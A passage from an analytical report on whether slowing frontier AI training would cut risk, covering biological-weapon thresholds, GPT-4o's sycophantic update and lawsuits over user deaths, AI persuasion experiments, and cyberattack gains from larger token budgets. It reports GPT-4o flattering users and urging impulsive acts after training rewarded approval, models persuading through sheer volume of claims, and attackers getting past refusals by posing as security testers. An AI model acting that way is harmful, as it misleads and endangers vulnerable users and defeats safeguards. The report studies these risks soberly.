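In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other tools on its own. OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, which on the company's scale means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic and Google also strengthened their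 safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out such help.

Hong and colleagues estimated how much AI helped a group of novices on average. Their interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to choose a precautionary rating when it couldn't exclude a dangerous level of help.

In an invented example, safeguards that cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A company could sensibly add them to every model with a chance just over 5%, even though about 19 in 20 of those models would not be dangerous. A High rating is therefore good evidence that a company is worried, but much weaker evidence that the model has the ability in question.

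Companies also have a practical reason to act before a trial shows a dangerous effect. A researcher who helped run this trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that safeguards take months to develop and get better with use. Companies that wait could lack working protections when they need them.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic defines two weapons thresholds in its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanied Mythos 5. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

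Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the known-weapons threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

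By September, Anthropic was using firmer language about known weapons for one model, judging that Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. For Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) returns to the more cautious wording, saying that Anthropic treats the model as having the capability. Anthropic placed both models below the novel-weapons threshold. It had updated that threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the June and September judgements may not use exactly the same standard.

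These judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic also says that once it has adequate safeguards for a capability, it may go into less detail about whether a model has it. That makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it leaves everyone else without a measurement of the capability.

### Tests with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest evidence is a set of planning exercises that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan a chemical attack, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the exercise had only ten participants, and the plans still faced problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve.

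The exercise that came closest to the novel-weapons threshold had a beneficial goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, spent 16 hours designing a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were generalists and three were specialists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

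That saving would be impressive if the estimate is right. The ranking is weaker evidence that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. If all six teams had been equally good, there would still have been a 20% chance of generalists taking the top two places. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how they would have done without it. The teams only had to produce a plan, whereas Hong's novices had to carry one out.

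### Which threshold a slowdown could protect

Slower capability growth would help most with novel weapons. If Anthropic is right that its models cannot yet replace rare specialists, a slowdown would delay the point at which they can. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, so a freeze now might preserve those weaknesses for some time.

It might not preserve them, because people could add better tools to existing models. They could also use specialised biology models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers used such models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and that a fairly small model can be enough for this kind of work. A limit on the largest training runs would miss models like these. Existing models could also be stolen. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a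 significant chance of getting at Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe states are making this a priority.

For known weapons, a slowdown may already be too late. Anthropic already treats some existing models as past this threshold, and the model mistakes that held back novices in 2025 are partly gone. A freeze in August 2025 would have kept those mistakes in the best available models, but a freeze today would only prevent further improvement. The risk from current models therefore depends more on who can use them and what help those users can get.

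Companies can change that without training a new frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by about 85%. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change added risk only if it also let through some dangerous questions, and any added risk came without a change to the underlying model. Anthropic could also tighten the filters again, which isn't possible with open-weight models.

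Checks on materials work whichever model an attacker uses. If a novice has a 1% chance of success without AI and 2% with it, and sellers start refusing four out of five dangerous orders, the chances fall to 0.2% and 0.4%, and the extra risk from AI falls by 80%. This assumes that refused buyers can't go elsewhere and that the model doesn't help them evade the check, an ability Anthropic tests for. Governments have begun to act. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a November report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

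The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of Hong's trial with current models. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and estimates the cost of the first at $1.9 million. If the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would require about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as in Hong's trial.

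If a larger trial found a large effect, a slowdown would have come too late to keep this help from novices, and the case for strict filters and checks on materials would be stronger. If it found little effect, a slowdown would have more left to prevent. Neither result would settle the question for novel weapons, because that threshold concerns skilled teams. To settle it, researchers would have to test trained scientists on unfamiliar problems, which is harder to do safely and to score.

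## GPT-4o and the harms of a widely used chatbot

A model might help a small number of hostile people with computer attacks or biological weapons. A popular chatbot can also harm people who came to it for advice or company. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rare type of bad reply reaches many people, and the model doesn't have to be at the frontier to produce it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a well-documented example. By the spring of 2025 the company had more capable models, but many people were still using GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

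### How an update made the model flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was in post-training. For ChatGPT's reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals. Some reward correct or safe answers, and others reward answers that users like. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

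An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The two replies tie when the ratings make up a third of the total. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply the training rewards, even if the model becomes no more capable.

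OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

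By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a quick repair mattered. OpenAI could make one only because it hosts the model itself.

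A limit on the size of training runs would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and each involved new post-training of the existing model.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The rollback removed the April update, but many later complaints concern GPT-4o more generally. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his loved ones and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

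OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm, to the extent that any cause can be assigned, to Raine's "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. Its lawyers say that the model directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. If the lawyers' count is right, the safeguards were responding to signs of danger, but the replies in between could still have been harmful.

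More cases followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the lawyers' request, which described eight of the cases, including five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" and that OpenAI tested it too little before release.

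The April update can't explain all of the alleged harm. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, claim that ChatGPT began giving him advice on drug use after GPT-4o came out in 2024. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. If these claims are true, GPT-4o was dangerous for some people even without the update.

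That remains very uncertain. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed one of the Soelberg cases to continue, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he was deciding whether it could run alongside a similar case in state court. He did not rule on what caused the deaths. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

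Even a full set of transcripts wouldn't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. Lawsuits also arise from the conversations that ended worst, not from those that persuaded someone to call a doctor. The cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death, but not how often that happens or whether the product does more harm than good for people in distress.

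### Taking the model away

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing users.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day by then, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The company did not change outside developers' access at that point, and business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

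OpenAI said it could retire GPT-4o because newer versions of GPT-5 had a better personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth. A freeze on new models might therefore have kept GPT-4o in service longer. But the improvements OpenAI listed were mostly in style and customisation, and it could probably have made many of them by changing an existing model.

Complaints continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit over conversations that his family, in hindsight, finds worrying from January 2026 until his death on 22 April. More than half of that period was after GPT-4o had left ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The family's claims are also unproven, but they suggest that plaintiffs' concerns extend beyond one unusually flattering model.

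### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Dataconomy (2025) applied this rate to more than 800 million weekly users and got over a million people a week. The table shows the calculation for 800 million users, and for 1.2 billion if the rates stayed the same.

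| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The first two rows count people who may be in distress, not people whom the model has harmed. Many of them would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. The same person can also appear in more than one row or week, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

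The estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's post doesn't give its system's error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the true rate of suicidal planning is 0.10%, and the system catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. At 800 million users, it would correctly flag 720,000 people and wrongly flag about 480,000. The total would be 1.2 million, as in the table, but two-fifths would be false alarms, and the system would have missed another 80,000 people.

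To get from distress to harm, one would need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly and how much worse those replies make things. OpenAI has published some evidence on the first part. It estimates that an update to GPT-5, together with other safeguards, cut the rate of substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that is right, the number of bad replies would fall by almost half even if the number of users grew by 50%:

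*1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.53*

The number of users would have to nearly triple to cancel the improvement. But OpenAI wrote the standards and did the measuring, and the replies that still fall short could be the most harmful ones. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so it isn't always clear what a good reply would be.

Still, these results are an encouraging sign of what post-training can do. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5. The company has also added parental controls and, more recently, safeguards that look for signs of danger across several conversations. It can make such changes without training a larger model, but it can also undo them, or weaken them by accident as it did in April 2025.

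### Persuasion by existing models

A company or campaign can also use a chatbot to influence people on purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then chatted with either a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

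The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Another group came from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to be the most persuasive.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
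| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still did worse than the AI.

The AI's advantage probably comes from its ability to write so much so quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor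 at telling which claims were false. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the exact mechanism is less certain than the advantage itself.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence between the two is more reliable, with an interval of 11 to 18 pence.

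These results don't show that AI can swing an election. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most people don't give a stranger's political message 14 minutes of attention. All the conversations were in writing, which may not suit people used to persuading others face to face. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than making a large donation.

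Most of the effect on people's opinions had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The AI could change how much persuasion takes place without being much more persuasive than a person. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate a million 14-minute conversations would cost almost £33 million in pay. Models remove most of that labour, but a campaign would still have to find a million people willing to talk. If it can find enough people, doubling the number of conversations would probably do more than switching to a model that is 20% more persuasive.

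Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best, so newer models may bring some further gain, which slower progress would delay. But a freeze today would leave every model in the study available, and most of their advantage seems to come from the speed they already have.

### Whether a slower race would give companies time to test

For both distress and persuasion, next year's risk depends heavily on how many people use existing products. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If frontier training stopped but ChatGPT still grew to 1.2 billion users, and the same share of them were in distress, a third more people in distress would be using it. Slower progress might slow that growth by making ChatGPT less attractive to new users, but critics of the 2023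 pause letter were right that a halt to training would leave most of this kind of harm in place.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the race itself makes products less safe, and that companies might test their models for longer if they did not have to match each rival's release. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits make this argument about GPT-4o. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that Nelson's parents allege OpenAI rushed the model out to keep up with competitors such as Google and skipped necessary safety tests. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting profit ahead of safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

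Several plaintiffs make the same allegation, but that does not independently confirm it. Internal messages or testing schedules would be much better evidence, and the courts may eventually make some public.

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update only partly supports the argument for slower scaling. The company does not mention a deadline or a rival's release. It says it had no test for sycophancy and trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts, so an extra month of the same tests might have led to the same decision. But OpenAI also admits that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some problems appear only after someone has used a chatbot for weeks, so finding them before a launch takes weeks of testing.

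Finding rare problems also requires many testers. Suppose an update causes a serious problem for one user in 10,000. A trial with 5,000 people has a 39% chance of including at least one such case, while a trial with 50,000 has a 99% chance. If the company misses the problem and releases the update to 800 million people, the problem will affect 80,000 of them. A slower race could make companies more willing to run the larger trial, although someone would still have to notice the problem and treat it as a reason to stop.

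OpenAI said after the rollback that it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Competition could tempt it to cut these steps short. A pause limited to frontier training wouldn't remove that temptation, because companies would still compete for users with the models they have. They might even put more effort into making those models warm and hard to leave. A required testing period for every major update would address the problem more directly and could apply whether or not frontier training slowed down.

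## GPT-5.3-Codex given more computing time

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further. A model can also become more capable without a change to its weights if a user lets it work for longer or connects it to better tools. A required testing period for updates would not cover these gains, because they don't require an update.

The best measurement of such a gain concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it would treat as "High" for computer security, a precautionary rating like the one it gave ChatGPT agent for biology. Two months later, a small research group found that the model's ability to attack computers depended heavily on how long testers let it work.

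### From 3.1 hours to 10.5

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney, applied METR's time-horizon method to cyberattacks. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the group's seven benchmarks, which range from short terminal commands to security contests and known flaws in real software. The group assembled 291 tasks, and ten professionals who test security by attacking systems helped estimate how long each would take a person. It then tested models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the best of early 2026. The 50% time horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

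The recent models in that trend could use up to two million tokens per task. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours at this limit. When Lyptus raised the limit to ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

That is 3.4 times as long. The study's own trend converts it into months of progress:

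*number of doublings = log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.76*

*1.76 × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months*

Giving this model five times as many tokens therefore improved its performance about as much as ten months of new models had at a fixed token limit. If new models improved half as fast, the same gain would equal 20 months of progress, so an old model's untapped ability matters more by comparison when frontier progress slows.

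The ten-month figure comes from one model and one set of tasks, and Lyptus's method may exaggerate the gain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, part of the improvement comes from a second try. A model with a 50% chance on a task would reach 75% this way even with the same token limit. The summary also gives the length of the longest task as 6.8 hours. If that is correct, the 10.5-hour estimate is longer than any task the model attempted and assumes that the fitted curve keeps the same shape beyond them.

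The study may also understate what models can do. In Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a request for funding, founder Sean Peters wrote that recent models would certainly exhaust the group's tasks at higher token limits. But he added that people can overstate the models' present abilities, because breaking into an organisation with even moderately good defenders is very different from solving isolated tasks. The tasks may therefore be too easy to find the limit of the models' abilities, and they may differ too much from a real attack for that limit to show how well the models would do in one.

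The extra tokens cost little compared with skilled labour. Peters puts a typical engagement with two professional testers at about $30,000 a week, or $375 an hour per tester for a 40-hour week. At that rate, 10.5 hours of one tester's time would cost about $3,900. In separate tests by Britain's AISI, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and never more than $60. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but an attacker could pay for dozens of failed runs and still spend less than the professional would charge.

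### How a tester's limit hides ability

AISI calculates its own time horizons for security tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It set the limit this low because models otherwise succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

If a model solves nearly every task, including the longest, its success-rate curve never falls to AISI's 80% mark within the data. AISI's longest task should take an expert only 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

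A constant limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but it is less useful for estimating what an attacker could do, since the attacker can choose any limit he can afford. AISI also used a simple scaffold, which lowers the scores further.

The ability to use a large token budget is fairly new. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests, run with the security company Irregular, of models from before and during November 2025. Many of the earlier models soon stopped improving as the budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. The newer ones made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These results were partly due to the scaffold, which included a tool that condensed the record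 of earlier work so that long attempts could fit into the models' limited memory.

AISI found that each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The next table extends this trend by two more steps. Its cost figures start from AISI's average of $10 per run at 50 million tokens and rest on the assumption that cost rises in proportion to the token limit.

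| Token limit | Success rate | Approximate cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $250 |
| 31 billion | 80% | $6,250 |

Each row needs 25 times as many tokens as the one above for the same gain of 25 points. The last two rows are guesses, because AISI did not test runs that long and the trend may not hold well before then. Even so, flattening returns are less reassuring than one might expect. The first step is the most alarming, since it multiplies the success rate by six for less than $10. A petty criminal might stop there, while an intelligence service could afford the bottom row for a target it cared about.

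Testing a model only once, at release, can underestimate what it can do. A company that tests with 2 million tokens might conclude that a model falls below a danger threshold, and a user with 50 million might find that it doesn't. Outsiders who don't know the token budget can't tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a short test.

### Capability that training leaves unused

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways of improving a model after its main training, such as giving it tools, prompting it better, or generating many answers and selecting one. These methods help with different tasks, so the paper compares them using a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by training a larger model.

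Most of the surveyed methods improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Methods that required further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. These figures come from other people's published results, not new experiments, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

Researchers have since measured larger effects on stronger models. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different scaffolds is one example. The Lyptus result also allows a rough calculation in Davidson's unit. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, making it 3.4 times as long takes about 15 times the effective compute:

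*10^(ln 3.4 / ln 2.8) ≈ 15*

A fifteenfold increase is about one year's growth in effective compute, so this method gives 12 months, compared with ten from the study's own trend. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because Whitfill's figure comes from small open models and mostly from ordinary software tasks.

Extra computing time helped less on AISI's cyber ranges. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Over 18 months of new models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8. If that progress was steady, the tenfold increase in tokens was equivalent to at most about five months of it. Steps completed and hours of task length are different measures, so this result doesn't refute the ten-month estimate, but it would be unwise to treat that estimate as a constant.

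In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) group these improvements by source. They call improvements that don't depend on a better base model "non-model gains", and argue that rules focused on training and pre-release tests increasingly miss them.

Inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more computing while a model runs. For example, the team cites a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed about as well as the larger o3-mini when a program repeatedly combined its candidate answers. During a slowdown, a smaller model that is already available can therefore partly replace a larger one that a rule keeps off the market.

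Systems gain comes from the scaffold that people build around a model. Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown vulnerability that attackers could have used. Building a good scaffold takes skill and many experiments, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it, sometimes for free, and a limit on training does not stop them.

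Asset gain comes from data or equipment that the developer doesn't have. A government might give a model its secret list of software flaws, or let it practise on a classified copy of an enemy's network. This is the least certain gain, because owners of such assets rarely publish results. Goemans and colleagues cite a case from Davidson's survey in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, which suggests that the effect could be very large for a narrow task. But few people have such assets, so asset gain does little for an ordinary criminal.

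The gains from better scaffolds and more computing time can also reinforce each other. A scaffold that lets a model test its own exploits helps it make good use of ten million tokens, which it might otherwise use repeating the same mistake.

Nine of the eleven people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in rules that don't apply only to companies training frontier models. They still argue for keeping rules on models and adding others for the people who build systems and the cloud companies that rent out computing. That position is reasonable given the evidence, whatever their employer would prefer. But their paper presents an argument without new measurements, and they call for better ones.

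### What more computing time cannot do

The main objection is that the base model still determines what scaffolds and tokens can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if frontier models remain the most capable.

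A test on codebreaking supports the objection. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, and its successes on the first tier rose from 42 to 47 of 49. The researchers concluded that the model had used the extra time to build and run attacks and had gained no new skill at breaking codes. On the harder tier, it broke nine more full-strength schemes, mostly by finding programming defects. Some of the remaining attacks were sound but needed more computation than sixteen hours allowed, and for some of the codes no practical attack exists.

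That distinction matters less to victims than to cryptographers, because someone whose messages a criminal reads through a programming defect is no better off than someone whose encryption the criminal broke mathematically. The researchers also suspected that a little human help at the end of a task could raise the results well above what the model achieved alone. Their test therefore shows a ceiling only for the model working by itself, and a determined attacker could help it.

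Extra computing time also brings diminishing returns on easier tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model, solved 76.1% of a set of security challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The higher limit removed about two-fifths of the failures, but the remaining challenges are presumably harder, and success can't rise above 100%. AISI expects the cost per success to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as more of the later tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from.

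More computing time doesn't help an attacker if the model refuses the task. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts and solved the other 9.4%, so it apparently solved everything it agreed to try. OpenAI's safeguards reduced its usefulness to an attacker far more than a smaller token budget would have. Some attackers do get around refusals, as the GTG-1002 group did by pretending to be security testers, and they then get the full benefit of the extra tokens.

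Running many agents at once is another way to use more computing power. Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that this adds little on the hardest problems. As with retrying, copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard tasks. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 agents would have a 63% chance of solving each task. If the model instead always solves the same 1% of tasks and never solves the others, 100 agents would still solve only 1%. Real tasks fall between these extremes, but harder tasks are probably closer to the second.

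Parallel agents also can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If eight hours of a ten-hour task consist of steps that each depend on the previous one, even a thousand agents need at least eight hours.

Naam's point is therefore strong evidence that a thousand agents would not jointly make a discovery that one of them could not make alone. It is much less reassuring about crime, where the agents don't have to work on the same problem. A gang willing to rob any company can send each agent to a different one and ignore the well-defended targets. The extra agents then raise the number of attempts in the formula for yearly harm, even though they add nothing to the chance of success against the hardest target.

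### How long risk could keep rising after training stops

An informal estimate from an online forum equates heavy spending on inference with 6 to 12 months of model progress. It would carry little weight alone, but the Lyptus study's figure of ten months falls within that span, and the five months from AISI's cyber ranges is just below it. A fair guess is that using more tokens on computer attacks can provide a gain equal to roughly six months to a year of model progress. Better scaffolds would add to this, but nobody can forecast well by how much.

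A well-funded attacker could get all ten months of progress on the first day by raising the token limit. Others would get it later, as computing becomes cheaper and useful scaffolds spread, so risk may keep rising after ten months.

Suppose training has stopped, an attacker's budget is fixed, and a dollar buys twice as many tokens each year (an invented rate). The attacker would then take about 2.3 years to go from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task. If the horizon grows with tokens as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, it would lengthen about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 4.3-fold a year on the study's trend for new models. An unchanged model would keep getting more useful, but its horizon would double a little over a third as often as on that trend. Faster price cuts, or any computing capacity that companies accumulate during a pause, would bring the same gain sooner without making it larger.

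A freeze would still prevent large gains in ability. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so the next model would probably have gained at least as much from extra computing as this one did. If its horizon were 6 hours at 2 million tokens, the same 3.4-fold gain would take it to about 20 hours, while the frozen model would stay near 10.5. A freeze would also stop the release of better base models that make elaborate scaffolds worthwhile. Because newer models gain more from extra computing and scaffolds, a later freeze would leave more unused ability in existing models. If developers had stopped at GPT-4o, people could have extracted far less additional ability from it.

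The risk from computer attacks could plausibly keep rising for one to three years after training stopped. A period closer to one year is more likely if attackers adopt large computing budgets quickly and defenders keep repairing flaws. A period closer to three years is more likely if the gains reach ordinary criminals slowly, or if someone finds a much better scaffold after a year or two. This range is a judgement from a few measurements. The number of attempts could keep growing for longer, since it depends on how many criminals take up methods that already work.

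There is much less reason to expect the same in other fields. Computer attacks suit long runs unusually well because the model can quickly check its own results. AISI cautions that its findings concern security tasks, and points to METR results suggesting that gains at high token limits may not hold for all software work. In biology, more tokens might improve the model's advice but can't give a novice hands-on skill.

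A company that hosts its model could reduce the rise by limiting how many tokens an unverified customer may spend on security work. Goemans and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which cloud companies watch for unusual surges in computing, but they doubt that misuse would stand out. The costs above support their doubt, since a $10 run looks much like an afternoon of ordinary programming. An attacker could also avoid an AI company's limit by renting servers and running an open-weight model.

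## Open-weight models and the spread of a capability

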